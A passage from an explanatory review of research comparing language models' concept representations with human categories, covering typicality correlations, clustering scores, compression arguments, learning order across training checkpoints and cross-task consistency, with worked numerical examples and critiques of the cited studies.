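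This is weaker evidence for an effect of model size than it sounds. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ranked them from outside estimates and treat the order as a rough guide to capability. The calculations use about a hundred data points, one for each pairing of a model with a human rater or listener, but they cover only five models. GPT-3.5, the oldest, scored well below the others on several measures and accounts for much of the trend. DeepSeek-V3 ranked second smallest, yet it tied with GPT-4.1 for the highest overlap.

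A model's place in the order also made no detectable difference to how well its emotion ratings matched people's, or to their overlap in the brain analysis. Hong and colleagues think this is because human concepts of emotion depend on bodily and social experience that text only partly conveys. But the way developers tune chatbots could also affect how they rate emotional words. Repeating the experiment with base models of different sizes from one family would help separate the two explanations.

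## Do categories in models have typical and marginal members?

The studies based on THINGS tested which objects belong together, not which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues tested both by comparing the vectors of more than 40 models with ratings from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

### Finding the categories

Most of the models were decoders, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The others included BERT and similar encoders, the part of CLIP that processes captions, and the static vectors of word2vec and GloVe. Many of the decoders were base models, but some had further training, so averages over all the models don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

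Shani and colleagues took one kind of vector for each item from the input layer, before the model had used any surrounding text, and another from the later layers, after it had processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

They then grouped the items with k-means, a standard method that does not use the human categories. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the program starts with that many provisional centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

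Adjusted mutual information measures how well the resulting groups match the human ones. Mutual information is the amount that an item's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other, counted in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Random groupings also share some information by accident, so the adjusted score is

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*),

where *I* is the mutual information, *E* is its average for random groupings with the same group sizes, and *M* is the average information in the two groupings, which *I* reaches when they are identical.

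Suppose people sort six items into three birds and three tools, and a model's groups have one bird and one tool swapped. Four of the six items are still in the right place, but the same is true of nine of the ten ways to split six items into two groups of three. The mutual information is 0.08 bits, the chance average is 0.17 and the maximum is 1, so the adjusted score is −0.11.

Shani and colleagues report average scores of about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. All the models did better than chance. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat decoders a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe scored almost as high as the best layers of modern decoders. Larger models did no better in English, but they did better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues suggest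 that only the larger models had learned from enough text in those languages.

The exact level of agreement is uncertain. The input-layer scores in the paper's appendix are all below 0.3, and below 0.1 for most decoders, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. BERT scores well in both sets of figures, so its standing against the decoders is more secure. The researchers also picked each model's best layer using the same human categories they scored it on. This favors large decoders, which have dozens of layers to pick from, over word2vec, which has only one, and so makes word2vec's result more impressive.

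### Robins and penguins

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating it with the human ratings. Here are some of the results for the input layer.

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
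| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT's 0.38, the paper's headline figure, comes from the smallest set of items. The correlation on the same items is −0.12 in the layer where BERT separates the categories best. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure.

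The paper's main text describes the numbers as similarity to the category's name, but its table captions describe them as similarity to the centre of a group. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. If so, a positive correlation would mean that the least typical items are closest to the centre in word2vec, but the researchers more likely reversed the human scale before calculating the correlations.

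They also seem to have calculated one correlation across all the categories together in each dataset. In the 552-item set, they mark correlations as low as 0.084 as statistically significant, which fits a calculation over all 552 items. Within a single category of about 55 items, a correlation would need to reach about 0.27 to be significant.

Combining categories can hide a good match between a model's typicality order and people's. Suppose people's typicality ratings put three fruits at ranks 1, 3 and 5 and three birds at ranks 2, 4 and 6, with 6 the most typical. A model orders the items within each category exactly as people do. But every fruit's vector is closer to the vector for "fruit" than any bird's vector is to the vector for "bird", so the fruits get ranks 4, 5 and 6 and the birds get 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation over all six items is only 0.2, although it is 1 within each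 category.

The low figures for decoders may therefore understate how well these models order the members of a category. But combining categories doesn't readily explain why word2vec did so much better than Llama, because the calculation was the same for both.

### Why Xu's results look better

Xu and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B, and their method put nine out of ten objects in the right category. The difference is partly due to the input. Xu and colleagues gave the model a definition of each object, while Shani and colleagues gave theirs only the word or a short sentence that adds almost nothing to it.

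The choice of layer also matters. Word2vec has to store everything it has learned about a word in one vector, while a decoder's input vector only has to hold enough for later layers to build on. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares models' vectors with their word associations, leaves out the input layer because its vectors tend to reflect a word's identity more than its meaning in context.

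Using later layers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same paper warns that their vectors tend to point in similar directions, so cosine similarity may depend more on what all the vectors share than on each word's meaning. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but appending a 10 to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.99. Small differences in that third number can then affect the similarity more than the first two numbers do.

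Averaging tokens may also put decoders at a disadvantage. If a decoder splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", it computes the vector for "pen" without using "guin", whereas an encoder uses both parts to compute both vectors. Shani and colleagues tried using only the last token in eight of the models, but found that averaging gave more consistent results.

The two studies also differed in what they compared each item with. Xu and colleagues used the average of the other members of its category, whereas Shani and colleagues say they used the category's name. The word "furniture" appears in different sentences from "chair" and "table", and Nava and Wyart's theory predicts that general words differ from specific ones even within one branch of a hierarchy. An average of chairs, tables and beds avoids this problem because it includes only specific items.

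Xu and colleagues' method used the human labels for every object except the one it was classifying, while k-means grouped the objects without any labels. Xu and colleagues also left out objects that belong to more than one category. The older ratings deliberately include doubtful members, such as a bandaid as an item of clothing, and k-means scores lower when it puts these in a different group.

Xu and colleagues didn't test typicality, so the results don't contradict each other on it. In their test, a penguin counts as correct if it is closer to the average for birds than to the average for any other category, however far away it is. Their success at ordering animals by size and speed shows that a base model's vectors can hold graded information within a category, at least when that information is requested in the prompt.

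### Asking models what is typical

Other researchers have found somewhat stronger typicality effects in vectors. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) cites an early study in which word2vec's correlation with human typicality averaged 0.29 across 16 categories. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that found correlations of about 0.40 for large versions of RoBERTa (an encoder) and GPT-2 (a base decoder). It also cites a study in which several models, including GloVe, exceeded 0.40.

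Gupta and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chatbot model, directly how typical items are on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked in five languages about eight categories, including animals, fruits and vehicles. For each language, they told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in a particular country. They averaged ten answers per item and calculated the correlation separately for each category.

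| Language | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

For the human data, people listed members of each category, and an item counted as more typical if more people listed it. The Portuguese lists came from children and the German ones from only 20 people, which may explain some of the weaker results. The amount of training text doesn't explain the order of the languages. By one outside estimate, French made up only 2.9 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o, compared with 28 per cent for English.

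Agreement also varied by category. It was high for animals in every language except Portuguese, but generally low, and sometimes negative, for professions, vegetables and vehicles. People in different countries disagreed about professions and vegetables, so a model that mixes what it has learned from several countries would have trouble matching the people in any one of them.

The English and French correlations are much higher than those Shani and colleagues found in vectors. But GPT-4o-mini was trained on more than next-token prediction, and the prompt explained typicality with the example of robins and penguins. The model may also have learned from psychology papers that report such ratings. So the result shows that a tuned chatbot can produce human-like typicality ratings, but not that its concepts are organised around typical members.

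*Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* reports an even closer match for GPT-4, another tuned model, which scored how typical texts, rather than single words, were of a concept. Its scores agreed better with one person's ratings than two people's ratings agreed with each other. An aggregate of its scores predicted one person's ratings as well as the average of at least three to six other people's ratings did. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that matches the average opinion can predict a person's ratings better than another single rater can, without being better than people in general at judging typicality.

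Typicality can also be tested without asking for a rating. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used lists of category members from Italian speakers. It took the members that people named most and least readily, put both into sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", and checked which sentence was more predictable to the model. Llama 3.1 70B did best. Its accuracy was almost 20 per cent higher when the two members differed greatly in how readily people named them than when they differed only slightly.

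This method suits base models because it only needs the probabilities they assign to text. But a sentence about apples may be more predictable than one about quinces simply because "apple" is a more common word. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare words of similar frequency or measure only how well the model predicts the category name.

Models are much less varied than people when naming a single member of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of many categories, and compared their answers in 20 of the categories with those of American undergraduates. People's most common answer was usually even more common among the models. Occupations were a slight exception, as 33 per cent of people and 32 per cent of models answered "doctor". People's less popular answers often almost disappeared among the models. Orange made up 14 per cent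 of people's first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

The census measures which answers models give, but a typicality test needs the whole ranking, so this result doesn't show that oranges are untypical fruit for the models. A model could rank every fruit exactly as people do and still give its top answer every time. The models' answers weren't strange either, since 92 per cent of them matched an answer from at least one person.

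### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models organise concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of detail. Any way of grouping items involves a trade-off. Fewer groups are simpler to describe but mix items that differ, while more groups keep the differences but take more information to specify. The researchers score a grouping by adding the two costs:

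*L* = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For *n* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it equals log₂ *n* minus the average, over all items, of log₂ of the size of the item's group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The number β sets how much distortion counts toward the total, and the researchers set it to 1. A lower total is better.

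Take six items at the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six together | 0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| {0, 1, 10} and {2, 11, 12} | 1 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| six groups of one | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

Both ways of splitting the six items into two groups of three have a complexity of log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, or 1 bit. In the first, the centres are 1 and 11, and four of the items are one unit from their centre, so the distortion is 4/6. In the second, the centres are 3.67 and 8.33, which are far from most of the items, so the distortion is higher.

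Shani and colleagues calculated this total for the human categories and for the groups that k-means found in the models' vectors. The k-means groups had lower totals at every number of groups tested. They conclude that language models are biased towards compact statistical structure, while people keep categories that seem inefficient because these support flexible reasoning.

But they measured distortion for both in the model's own space. K-means looks for the groups with the lowest distortion in that space, so the human categories are at a disadvantage. In the example, suppose the six points are the model's vectors and a person's categories are {0, 1, 10} and {2, 11, 12}. These categories appear very inefficient. But the person may see the item at 10 as similar to those at 0 and 1, and the item at 2 as similar to those at 11 and 12. If the distances came from the person's similarity judgements,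 the person's groups would have lower distortion than the model's.

K-means ignores complexity, so its groups aren't guaranteed to have the lower total of complexity and distortion. But the adjusted mutual information scores had already shown that the human categories differ from the k-means groups, and categories that differ from those groups will usually have more distortion. The comparison therefore adds little to that finding and doesn't show that people compress less efficiently.

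The totals are also hard to compare between models, because distortion depends on the lengths of the vectors. If all six points were a tenth as far apart, their pattern would be the same, but every distortion would be a hundredth as large. Putting all six items in one group would then give a total of only 0.26, compared with 1.01 for the two sensible groups.

Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation (−0.20) between a model's total and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They take this to suggest that human inefficiency serves flexibility. But the result doesn't concern people, and they tested only 13 models, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

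A fairer test measures human categories in a space based on human judgements. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) did this for household containers in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*. Dutch and French speakers named pictures of 192 containers, and 65 Dutch speakers sorted the same pictures into piles by overall similarity. The researchers used the piles to calculate how much a listener could learn from a name about which container the speaker meant, and compared this with the best possible result for names of the same complexity.

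The names came close to this limit. Inefficiency, the distance from the best possible trade-off, was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French. For each language, the researchers made 10,000 artificial naming systems by shuffling which containers the names applied to. The inefficiency of these systems averaged about 0.3, and none was as efficient as the real one. The study covers only two closely related languages, and everyday container names differ from broad categories such as furniture. But it shows that human categories can be highly efficient when people's own judgements define what is similar.

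Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, applied a similar measure to the names models give colours. The models varied widely in how closely they matched English speakers and how efficiently they named colours, and the larger models tuned to follow instructions did better on both. The researchers also had models repeatedly learn an artificial naming system from examples and pass on their own version. Starting from random systems, the models moved towards more efficient ones, as people do in similar experiments. But only Google's Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of efficient systems found in people, while the other leading models ended up with simpler ones.

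The colour results partly support Shani and colleagues, because most of the models tended towards simpler systems than people use. But the human systems are also nearly optimal by this measure, so the two kinds of system differ in how much detail they keep but are similarly efficient.

### Is next-token prediction special?

Models can form human-like categories without being trained on next-token prediction. BERT learned by filling in blanks, and word2vec learned by telling a word's real neighbours from fake ones. Both produced categories about as human-like as those of large decoders, and their typicality correlations in the input layer were higher than the decoders'.

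All three kinds of training reward a model for distinguishing words that fit a context from those that don't. That seems enough to produce the broad categories, as the work on co-occurrence would predict. Xu and colleagues' results with base models show that next-token prediction can produce human-like categories, but Shani and colleagues' results don't suggest that it does so better than other ways of learning from text.

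Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding language and generating it may require different mechanisms. To check whether training text explained the difference between encoders and decoders, they compared models from four families with more closely matched data (GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5). T5, the only family with an encoder, formed groups that matched human categories better than the others' did. They acknowledge that other differences between the families could still explain this result.

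The typicality results only weakly support such a broad claim. BERT's lead over Llama 3 70B is clear in the input layer, but largely disappears in the layers where each model separates categories best. BERT's correlations in those layers are −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 for the three datasets, Llama's are −0.11, 0.02 and 0.05, and Word2vec does better than both.

The order is reversed on similarity ratings, where Llama 3 70B did much better than BERT in Xu and colleagues' test. But Llama also had the definitions, far more parameters and far more training text. To isolate the effect of next-token prediction, researchers would need to train networks of the same size on the same text, changing only what they predict, and then compare their typicality rankings with people's, one category at a time.

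## Do models and children learn concepts in the same order?

Comparing finished models with adults shows which categories they share, but not how either acquired them. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to see what the model learns first. Psychologists have long studied what children learn first. One theory of neural networks predicts that both models and children learn the broadest distinctions first.

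### Broad distinctions first

In their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004), the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a small neural network that learned to predict properties of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. The network's internal vectors first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. Psychologists had argued for decades that children's concepts develop in this same pattern, called progressive differentiation.

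The network learned the broad distinctions first, although nothing in its training required that order. To find out why, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli simplified the network until they could solve its equations exactly (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, 2018). In their version, each item has its own input. One table of weights turns that input into a hidden vector, and a second table turns the hidden vector into predictions about the item's properties. After each example, the training program adjusts both tables slightly to reduce the squared error.

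The network learns a table of items and properties, which singular value decomposition splits into distinctions such as animal against plant, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns these distinctions independently of one another. A distinction has to pass through both tables of weights, so its current strength in the network, *a*, is the product of two weights. The correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight. At first both are close to zero and the corrections are tiny. They grow as the weights grow, then shrink again as the error disappears. In suitable units of time,

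speed of learning = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where *s* is the distinction's strength in the data. This produces an S-shaped curve, with a long period of little change, a rapid rise and a levelling off. If *a* starts at a small value ε, learning the distinction takes a time of about (1/*s*) × ln(*s*/ε), so stronger distinctions take less time.

In the seven-word hierarchy worked out earlier, the plant–animal distinction had a strength of 1.5 and the flower–tree distinction 0.75. The next table shows how much of each a network would have learned at different times if both started at 0.001. The last column is for a network with only one table of weights.

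| Time | Two tables, strength 1.5 | Two tables, strength 0.75 | One table, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 21% | 3% | 86% |
| 3 | 84% | 11% | 95% |
| 4 | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The formula gives a learning time of 4.9 units for the stronger distinction and 8.8 for the weaker one. The network with one table learns both at the same pace, although it can make the same predictions at the end. A hierarchy in the data therefore produces stages only if the network has more than one layer.

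The stages lead to temporary mistakes. Once the network has separated animals from plants but not birds from fish, it makes the same predictions for a canary and a salmon. Only the canary can fly, so the network's prediction for "can fly" is halfway between yes and no for both. The salmon's score for flying rises before it falls, even though the training data never include a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children saying that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience.

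The theory also predicts that the network generalises more narrowly as training proceeds. If the network learns early in training that a pine has some new property, it extends the property to roses and other distant relatives. Later, it extends the property only to close relatives, because the vectors have moved apart. Children's generalisations also tend to become more specific with age.

### From properties to next tokens

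Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply this theory to their simplified model of next-token prediction, in which the context vectors can be set freely. If the training objective is squared error, this is mathematically the same problem as the two-table network, so the time to learn a component is again roughly proportional to 1 divided by its singular value. In the small table of dog, trout, apple and tulip, the animal–plant component had a singular value of 1.73 and the other two had singular values of 1. With very small starting weights, the network would learn to separate animals from plants in about 58 per cent of the time it needed to learn the other two components.

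Real language models don't train on squared error, and under their objective the components affect one another as they grow. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order in experiments but could not prove it.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on their artificial sentences about organisms. By the 20th pass through the data, the transformer recognised the contexts that fit any animal and those that fit any plant. It learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between the 40th and 200th passes. It learned the broader groups first, as predicted, but the researchers had built the hierarchy into the sentences. They examined GPT-2 only after training, so their GPT-2 results provide no evidence about the order in which it learned concepts.

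Another of their experiments shows that a network can learn a distinction early even if it isn't broad. They trained a network to recognise four classes of handwritten digits, none broader than another, with 100 images for each of two classes and 10 for each of the others. The network separated the two common classes by the 13th training step but still confused the two rare ones at the 55th. A distinction can be strong because it covers many items or because its items are common, so the theory predicts that broad distinctions come first only when they are also the stronger ones. In ordinary text, some words are thousands of times more common than others, so a model might separate cats from dogs before it separates vertebrates from invertebrates.

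### Evidence from real training runs

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tracked the next-token probabilities of GPT-2 small, a base model, throughout its training. When the model learned a construction, its predictions reflected a word's general class before they reflected the particular word. A model might, for instance, treat all verbs of giving alike before it learns that "donate" fits fewer sentence patterns than "give". Different kinds of behaviour also appeared abruptly and in sequence, as the S-shaped curves would suggest. But these classes concern how words behave in sentences, so the result doesn't show that the model separated animals from plants before birds from fish.

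*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* reports an order closer to the opposite. This 2025 study used sparse autoencoders to extract features from checkpoints of a model trained on English and Japanese, and classified a sample of 100 features at each checkpoint. Many early features responded to tokens with nothing obvious in common. The model then seemed to learn about individual tokens before more abstract concepts, and features that linked the two languages came late in training.

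The two findings are compatible, because the breadth of a feature is different from the order in which a model learns distinctions. An autoencoder's "animal" feature may stay off for a robin even if the model learned to separate animals from plants early in training. Counting broad and narrow features therefore can't show whether the model learned the broad distinctions first.

Shani and colleagues measured categories more directly in 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens into training. The adjusted mutual information between the model's groups and the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45, or 80 per cent of its final level, in the first 100,000 steps. They describe this as the first 10 per cent of training, but 100,000 of 557,000 steps is 18 per cent.

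Agreement then improved only slowly, while the best match to the human categories moved from the 29th layer to the 23rd. Shani and colleagues suggest that the model first relies on memorisation in its deep layers and later finds a more efficient arrangement. They also speculate that such reorganisation might explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly. They did not test either explanation by intervening on the model.

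The early rise fits a theory in which the strongest distinctions come first and weaker ones take much longer. But it doesn't show which distinctions the model learned first, because the researchers scored every checkpoint against categories at a single level, such as furniture and birds. A model that learned to separate birds from fruit before living things from artefacts could produce the same curve. Scoring the same checkpoints against broader and narrower groupings would show the order.

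### A test of category size

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of speech and text models. They looked for directions in a model's vectors along which the distances between nouns match the number of WordNet links between them. They fitted the directions on some nouns and tested them on others. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.12 at 70 million parameters to 0.29 at 1.4 billion in the Pythia family of base models, and reached about 0.42 in the larger Llama 2 models.

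In their appendix, they checked whether larger WordNet categories emerged earlier in training, as they took Saxe's theory to predict. The larger categories did not emerge earlier. The main groups of mammals, such as primates, rodents and carnivores, did not separate from one another before dogs and cats separated within the carnivores.

This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The analysis appears to use Wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of sound rather than by predicting the next token. The model's match with WordNet was only about 0.10, and versions of the same size trained on music or environmental sounds scored about 0.07. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech model's score to sound, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also share a word. A model that has learned little about meaning provides little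 evidence about the order in which meanings are learned. A category's size is also only a rough guide to its strength, because a large category of rare words may have a small singular value.

Orhan and colleagues' main result is that the speech model's vectors first reflected the similarities between speech sounds, then some relations between word meanings, and then the grammatical structure of sentences. Children also learn to distinguish speech sounds before they understand and produce complex sentences. But the researchers compared the timing of all three only in the speech model, because the text models start from tokens and have no speech sounds to learn. They leave open whether word meaning comes before grammar.

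### Infants' categories and first words

Most of the evidence that children start with broad categories comes from infants who can't yet talk. Saxe and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Frank Keil, Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough to support the view that children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones. If that is right, the parallel with Rogers and McClelland's network is close, because infants, like the network, learn from objects and their properties.

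The parallel is weaker for words. Children learn names fastest at the basic level, the middle level that adults prefer when naming things, so "dog" tends to come before both "animal" and "poodle". Saxe and colleagues argue that this need not conflict with the infant evidence, since an infant could separate animals from other things long before learning a name for any of them. Differences in how common names are may give the basic level an advantage, but they can't be the whole explanation, because people often learn the basic level first even in experiments with invented categories, where researchers control how often each name appears.

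The theory can give the basic level an advantage, but only with an unusual pattern of similarities. Suppose eight items are divided equally into birds, fish, trees and flowers. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other member of its group, 0.2 to each item in the neighbouring group (a bird to a fish, or a tree to a flower) and 0 to everything else. For a robin, the strength of the distinction between animals and plants is its total similarity to all the animals minus its total similarity to the plants. The strength of the distinction between birds and fish is its total similarity to the birds minus its total similarity to the fish, ignoring the plants.

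| Similarity of a bird to a fish | Strength of animal–plant | Strength of bird–fish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 |

For the network to learn to separate birds from fish first, as in the second row, a robin would have to be more similar to an oak than to a trout. The same condition applies to any symmetrical hierarchy of this kind, however many groups it has. A few properties, such as how animals move, might meet this condition, but it seems unlikely that everything a child knows about animals would. The preference for basic-level words probably depends on something the theory leaves out, such as what people find useful to say.

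A language model is trained on words like "animal", "bird" and "robin" from the start, so it can't first learn a category from experience and then attach a name to it, as infants seem to. The closest equivalent would be a model whose vectors distinguish concepts it can't yet name correctly. None of these checkpoint studies measured both the vectors and the naming for the same concepts.

### The amount of input

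Children also learn from far less language than the models do. Orhan and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears about ten million words in the first year. The speech model needed about a billion, including repetitions, before its vectors clearly reflected the similarities between speech sounds. Across the structures they studied, they estimate that the models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much data as children.

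The gap is even larger for OLMo-7B. By step 100,000, when its categories were approaching their final level of agreement with people's, it had processed roughly 450 billion tokens. A child hearing ten million words a year would need tens of thousands of years to hear that much. The model may not have needed all that text to form the broadest categories, since its agreement with people was already rising well before then.

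Part of the difference may come from what children learn outside language. Orhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech models needed less speech to learn the structure of speech sounds if they had first trained on ambient noise. An infant likewise has months of sights and sounds to learn from before saying a first word, so counting only the words a child hears understates the input behind the child's concepts.

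## Does a model keep and use one concept structure across tasks?

Most comparisons between models and people use one task at a time, such as picking the odd one out. If a model's similarities between concepts change from task to task, a match with people on one task is weak evidence of a match on the others. Even if the structure is stable, the model might not use it when it answers. Du and colleagues found only moderate agreement between one tuned model's choices and its own vectors, which is a reason to doubt that the structure is stable.

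### Three tasks and thirty words

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) compared three standard psychology tasks, using the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. For the first, they used existing lists of features that Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had written and four raters had checked against every item. For the second, 18 Americans made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For the third, ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

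The researchers turned the results of each task into a three-dimensional map with similar items close together. To compare two maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculated how much of one map's variation the other explained.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, did the same tasks. In the feature task, it listed features for each item and then answered yes or no for every item-feature pair.

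| Tasks compared | Agreement among people | Agreement within GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human maps agreed despite differences in language, country and task. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people draw on a common core of concepts in all three tasks, and that GPT-3 may not. They point out that changing the instructions can change a language model's vector for a word.

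Most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from its ratings. Its features agreed with its choices as well as people's choices agreed with their ratings. Its features also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, slightly more than the human features did, while its own ratings accounted for only 51 per cent. The model may have had trouble expressing similarity as a number from 1 to 7, which would be a narrower problem than having no stable concepts.

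The high figures are also less impressive than they look, because the items come from two very different groups. Two invented one-dimensional maps illustrate this.

| Item | Position on first map | Position on second map |
|---|---|---|
| hammer | −6 | −4 |
| saw | −5 | −6 |
| drill | −4 | −5 |
| snake | 4 | 6 |
| lizard | 5 | 4 |
| turtle | 6 | 5 |

On the first map, the hammer is closer to the saw than to the drill, and the snake is closer to the lizard than to the turtle. The second map reverses both orderings. Yet each map accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the other, because both place the tools far from the reptiles. Agreement of 96 per cent therefore doesn't guarantee that people's finer distinctions were stable across tasks. Each human map also pooled many people's answers, so the study shows that groups are consistent but is weaker evidence about any one person.

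Two of Google's instruction-tuned FLAN models also gave inconsistent results on the choices and ratings, and one failed to separate tools from reptiles in its ratings. Asking models to reason step by step brought some of them closer to people, but none became as consistent across tasks as the human groups. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and thirty words from two categories are a small sample of concepts.

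### A model's choices and its vectors

*From Associations to Activations* used a much larger vocabulary and newer models, but did not compare them with people. It tested eight instruction-tuned decoder models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. In one task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and chose the two most related to it. Each noun went through 313 such trials, enough to pair it once with every other noun. In the other task, the model named five words it associated with a noun, and did so 126 times per noun.

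The researchers treated two nouns as similar in behaviour if they led to similar responses. They then correlated this behavioural similarity with the similarity between the models' internal vectors, averaging over all layers and four kinds of prompt.

| Compared with a model's own vectors | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| vectors of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| the model's choices from 16 words | 0.43 |
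| FastText | 0.20 |
| the model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's choices reveal a good deal about its vectors, but the vectors of other models reveal more. The choices also add some information specific to the model. For nouns not used to fit the prediction, FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9 per cent of the variation in similarity. Adding the model's behaviour raised this to 58.7 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from the choices.

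The weak result for free association may reflect the task more than the model's concepts. Suppose a model always answers "robin" with bird, red, breast, worm and winter, and "thrush" with bird, song, nest, snail and brown. The two lists share one word out of five, so their cosine similarity is 0.2, even if the model's vectors for robin and thrush are close. For most pairs of nouns, the lists share almost no words, so the task can't show which of two distant pairs is further apart. Choosing from a fixed set of nouns avoids this problem because every noun is a possible response to every other.

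The nearest neighbours support this explanation. For a typical noun, 20 per cent of the five nearest neighbours according to the choices were also among the five nearest according to the vectors. The figure was 18 per cent for free associations, and chance would give about 0.1 per cent. The two tasks differed mainly on nouns that are further apart, where free association provides little information.

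How researchers obtain the vectors also affects the result. When the prompt asked about the noun's meaning or set one of the tasks, the vectors matched the choices best about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. When the researchers averaged each noun's vector over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came at about 72 per cent, and the average correlation was lower. Xu and colleagues found that a base model's similarities hardly depend on the examples in its prompt, but they tested only one task, and models do less well when the task changes.

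When a model's behaviour and its vectors disagree, the vectors may be closer to how people organise concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models and people understand abstract concepts, reports that structures inside Gemma models sometimes matched people better than the models' answers did. A model can evidently contain information that its answers don't reflect.

### If birds are daxable, are robins?

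People use concepts to extend what is true of a category to its members. Someone who learns that birds have a certain hormone will expect robins to have it. On Collins and Quillian's account, people do this by following the "is-a" link from robin to bird. The psychologist Steven Sloman challenged this view in 1998. He found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. If people relied only on category membership, they should have treated robins and penguins alike. Sloman suggested that they might instead judge how similar each bird is to birds in general.

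Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested both explanations on language models in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. In earlier work, researchers including Misra had looked mainly at models' answers and assumed that a category's properties should pass to all its members equally. Rodriguez et al. asked models questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. "Daxable" is an invented word, so a model can't answer from what it has learned about real birds.

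The researchers took categories and their members from THINGS, then added an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half as dissimilar as possible. They measured similarity in two ways, with vectors for word senses and with dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. By the second measure, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), and a cabinet is much less similar (0.08).

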